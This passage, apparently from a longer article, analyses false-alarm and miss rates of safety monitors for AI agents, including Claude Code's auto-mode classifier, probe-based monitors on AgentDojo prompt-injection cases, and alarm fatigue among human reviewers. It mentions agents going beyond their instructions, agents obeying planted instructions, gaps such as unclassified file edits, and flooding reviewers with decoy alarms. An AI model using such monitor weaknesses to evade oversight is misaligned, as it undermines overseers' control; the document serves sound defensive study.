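1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20. Even the 0.05% rate from the first example gives a 39% chance over 1,000 steps. To keep the chance at or below 1% over 1,000 steps, the rate per step can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000, which is also the rate Axelsson asked for.

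Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If an agent is repairing a login system, a detector that flags one step for handling passwords may flag the next 50 as well. If each of n steps has a false alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is between p and np, however the steps are related. For ten steps at 5%, that is between 5% and 50%. A rate of 1 in 100,000 per step therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm in a 1,000-step task to at most 1%. If a false alarm at one step always meant false alarms at all the others, a rate of 1% per step would be enough.

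Dependence between false alarms changes who gets them, but not how many there are on average. A thousand ten-step tasks with a 5% false alarm rate per step produce an average of 500 false alarms. These interrupt about 401 tasks if the alarms are independent, but only about 50 if an alarm at one step means an alarm at all ten. Most users would prefer the alarms to be concentrated this way, but the 50 interrupted tasks may all belong to people in one profession.

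Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system designed to tolerate false alarms that accumulate over many actions. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and auto mode uses a classifier to check its riskier actions before they take effect. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. At that rate, a task with 100 independent actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 1,000 has a 98% chance.

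This is tolerable because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Claude learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a person, or ends the program if nobody is there to ask. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless actions would produce an average of 20 false alarms, so a very long unattended job could end this way even if the agent did nothing wrong.

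Anthropic's first-stage filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage that reasons about each flagged action cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

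### An audit of agent monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether monitors that rank cases well also make good alarms. In each of four settings, Gao set thresholds on one group of harmless cases, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10%, then applied them unchanged to new cases.

The monitors in the table combine a model's activations with information from the visible text, except in the fourth row, where the monitor uses only activations averaged over the whole request.

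| Setting | What the monitor has to detect | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request with high stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | A model about to refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | An agent about to obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
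| AgentDojo, averaged activations | The same | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent about to fail a task on a website | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

In AgentDojo, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads tool output containing a hidden instruction. The monitor reads the activations just before the agent's next action and predicts whether the agent will follow the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. Many cases contained both safe and unsafe attempts.

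At the 5% setting, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks individual attempts, while the threshold depends on the highest-scoring attempt in each harmless case. Gao's method set the threshold at the second-highest of 100 such scores, so two of the harmless cases scored at least as high as every unsafe attempt in the test.

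The 10% thresholds failed differently, with the combined monitor raising false alarms on 15 of 75 cases (20.0%) and a monitor that read activations at the last token doing so on 14 (18.7%). If the new cases had come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The agent's tasks had changed between the two groups, and so had the scores of harmless cases.

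False-alarm rates also varied by task. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% across AgentDojo, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. The overall rate would have badly understated false alarms in a workplace that mostly used Slack.

Gao found that adding activations to the text raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. It brought no gain on AgentDojo. None of the monitors met Gao's preset standard of catching at least 80% of bad cases at both settings.

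The AgentDojo result is also less general than it looks. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and got 38, and catching none of them is consistent with a true detection rate as high as 9%. Each case was also attempted ten times, which represents a system that retries its tasks. With one attempt per case and new thresholds, the combined monitor caught nine of 14 unsafe cases at the 10% setting, with an actual false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

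Another experiment by Gao shows why AUROC can be a poor basis for choosing a monitor. Gao retrained the LASR monitor to rank cases better, focusing on the range where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more cases (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). Gao calls this result exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% setting did worse than the original.

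### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Gao had too few harmless cases to choose a threshold for the last setting in the audit. The minimum number needed follows from a short argument.

Collect m independent harmless cases and set the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises the alarm. Let s be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold allows too many false alarms only if it lies below s, which requires all m cases to have scored below s. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep it at or below δ:

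(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence, the rule produces these minimums:

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 |

ST-WebAgentBench provided 23 harmless cases, enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of about 12% but not 10%. Gao's monitor therefore raised no alarms on this benchmark, and Gao did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

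These numbers are minimums. A threshold at the highest harmless score may miss most attacks, and a larger sample lets the operator choose a lower threshold with the same guarantee. With 372 harmless cases for LASR, Gao could use the 12th-highest score as the threshold for the 5% setting. Simply counting off 5% of the cases would put it at the 18th or 19th, but the higher threshold leaves a margin for bad luck in the sample.

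A busy service can easily collect 6,000 sessions. If 10 sessions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 6,000 contains 0.06 harmful ones on average, so the operator can treat nearly all of them as harmless without labelling them. Measuring the detection rate is much harder than measuring the false alarm rate, because a million sessions contain only 10 harmful examples.

The 1,000 steps of a long task are not 1,000 independent cases, so it is safer to treat each harmless task as one case and record its highest score. Then 299 independent tasks are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per task, no matter how the steps within each task depend on one another. The guarantee fails if the agent's work changes, as it did in AgentDojo.

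### Alarm fatigue

A threshold that satisfies the cost rule can still fail if people stop responding to the alarms. In hospitals, this is called alarm fatigue. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* reports that between 72% and 99% of alarm sounds in intensive care are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a similar range for patient monitors and reports that nurses must respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day.

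*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, although only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to clinical action. In a survey described in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue may lead staff to silence or ignore alarms, and 81% blamed the number of false alarms. According to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the US Food and Drug Administration attributed 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms, but that count doesn't show how many of those alarms had followed a run of false ones.

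Anthropic has measured something similar with Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each risky action. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one of each tester's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

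Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But real users behave similarly, and start a quarter of interactive sessions with approval requests switched off, much as tired nurses silence monitors. Users are more careful when the question is rarer and more substantial, and reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve.

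Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Axelsson also repeats old advice to burglars to attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly flood an AI system's reviewers with harmless requests that look suspicious.

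### Published rates

Developers and researchers publish false-alarm figures that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they count different things. For auto mode, Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% of harmless actions, while the payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block.

The third comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as a request to clean up old files without saying which ones. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 dangerous ones. Many of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to its classifier.

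| System | Published rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | Conversations, harmless or not |
| Probe and classifier, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% refused; 5.5% sent to a second check | Requests, harmless or not |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, justified or not |
| Auto mode, Anthropic staff | 0.4% | Harmless actions |
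| Auto mode at Gusto | About 10% | Sessions with a block, justified or not |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | Harmless actions |
| AgentDojo monitors, Gao | 18.7% to 20.0% | Cases with up to ten safe attempts |
| Hospital monitors | 72% to 99.5% | Alarms that were false |

The hospital row gives the share of alarms that are false, while the other rows give the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The detector at the start of this section raises an alarm on only 0.05% of harmless cases, but 98% of its alarms are false, about the same share as for the worst monitors in intensive care.

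Session length also affects the comparison. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5 but publishes its rate per session. If a session has 20 independent requests, a rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.26% per request, and refusing 0.05% of requests would affect about 1% of sessions. On that assumption, the gap between Fable 5 and the weapons classifier is about fivefold rather than a hundredfold. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects.

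The remaining differences come from the traffic and what the developer counts. Anthropic's staff mostly gave Claude ordinary work, while the independent test consisted entirely of hard cases, so 0.4% and 19.8% can both be accurate. Several rows also include correct alarms, so their figures are upper limits on false alarms. A useful figure would come with its unit, the kind of traffic, the handler and the detection rate at the same threshold.

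### Tolerable ranges

No published standard sets an acceptable number of false alarms. The ranges below are the author's estimates, and the assumptions behind them matter more than the exact figures. The author assumes that a user sends 20 requests each working day, that 10 in every million sessions are harmful, and that the detector catches nine of those 10.

| Handler | Assumed limit | Arithmetic | Tolerable false-alarm rate |
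|---|---|---|---|
| Silent second check | 1% to 2.5% extra computation, if each check costs 25% as much as the answer | 1% / 25% to 2.5% / 25% | 4% to 10% of requests |
| Fallback to a weaker model | One every 10 to 25 working days | 1/500 to 1/200 | 0.2% to 0.5% of requests |
| Refusal | One every 100 to 250 working days | 1/5,000 to 1/2,000 | 0.02% to 0.05% of requests |
| Human review | One to three false alarms for each real one | 9 to 27 in a million | 0.001% to 0.003% of sessions |

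The first range includes the 5.5% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues sent to a second check. The limits for fallback and refusal are guesses about users' patience, based on treating a needless refusal as ten times as bad as a needless fallback. An operator guarding against a catastrophe could reasonably exceed both limits, as Anthropic did in biology.

Human review has the tightest limit because too many false alarms make reviewers worse at catching real ones. Hospital staff ignore alarms when only 5% to 13% of them lead to action, so the estimate sets a minimum of one real alarm in four. At 10 minutes each, the resulting 18 to 36 alarms would take three to six hours to review. The 0.05% detector from the first example would need a second check before its alarms reached reviewers. If that check let through 5% of the 500 false alarms, reviewers would see 25, which is within the range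 of 18 to 36.

When an alarm ends an agent's work, the operator should set these limits per task. A refusal rate of 0.02% per step would stop about 18% of harmless 1,000-step tasks, if the steps were independent. Auto mode's rate is 20 times higher, but the same task would need only about four retries on average.
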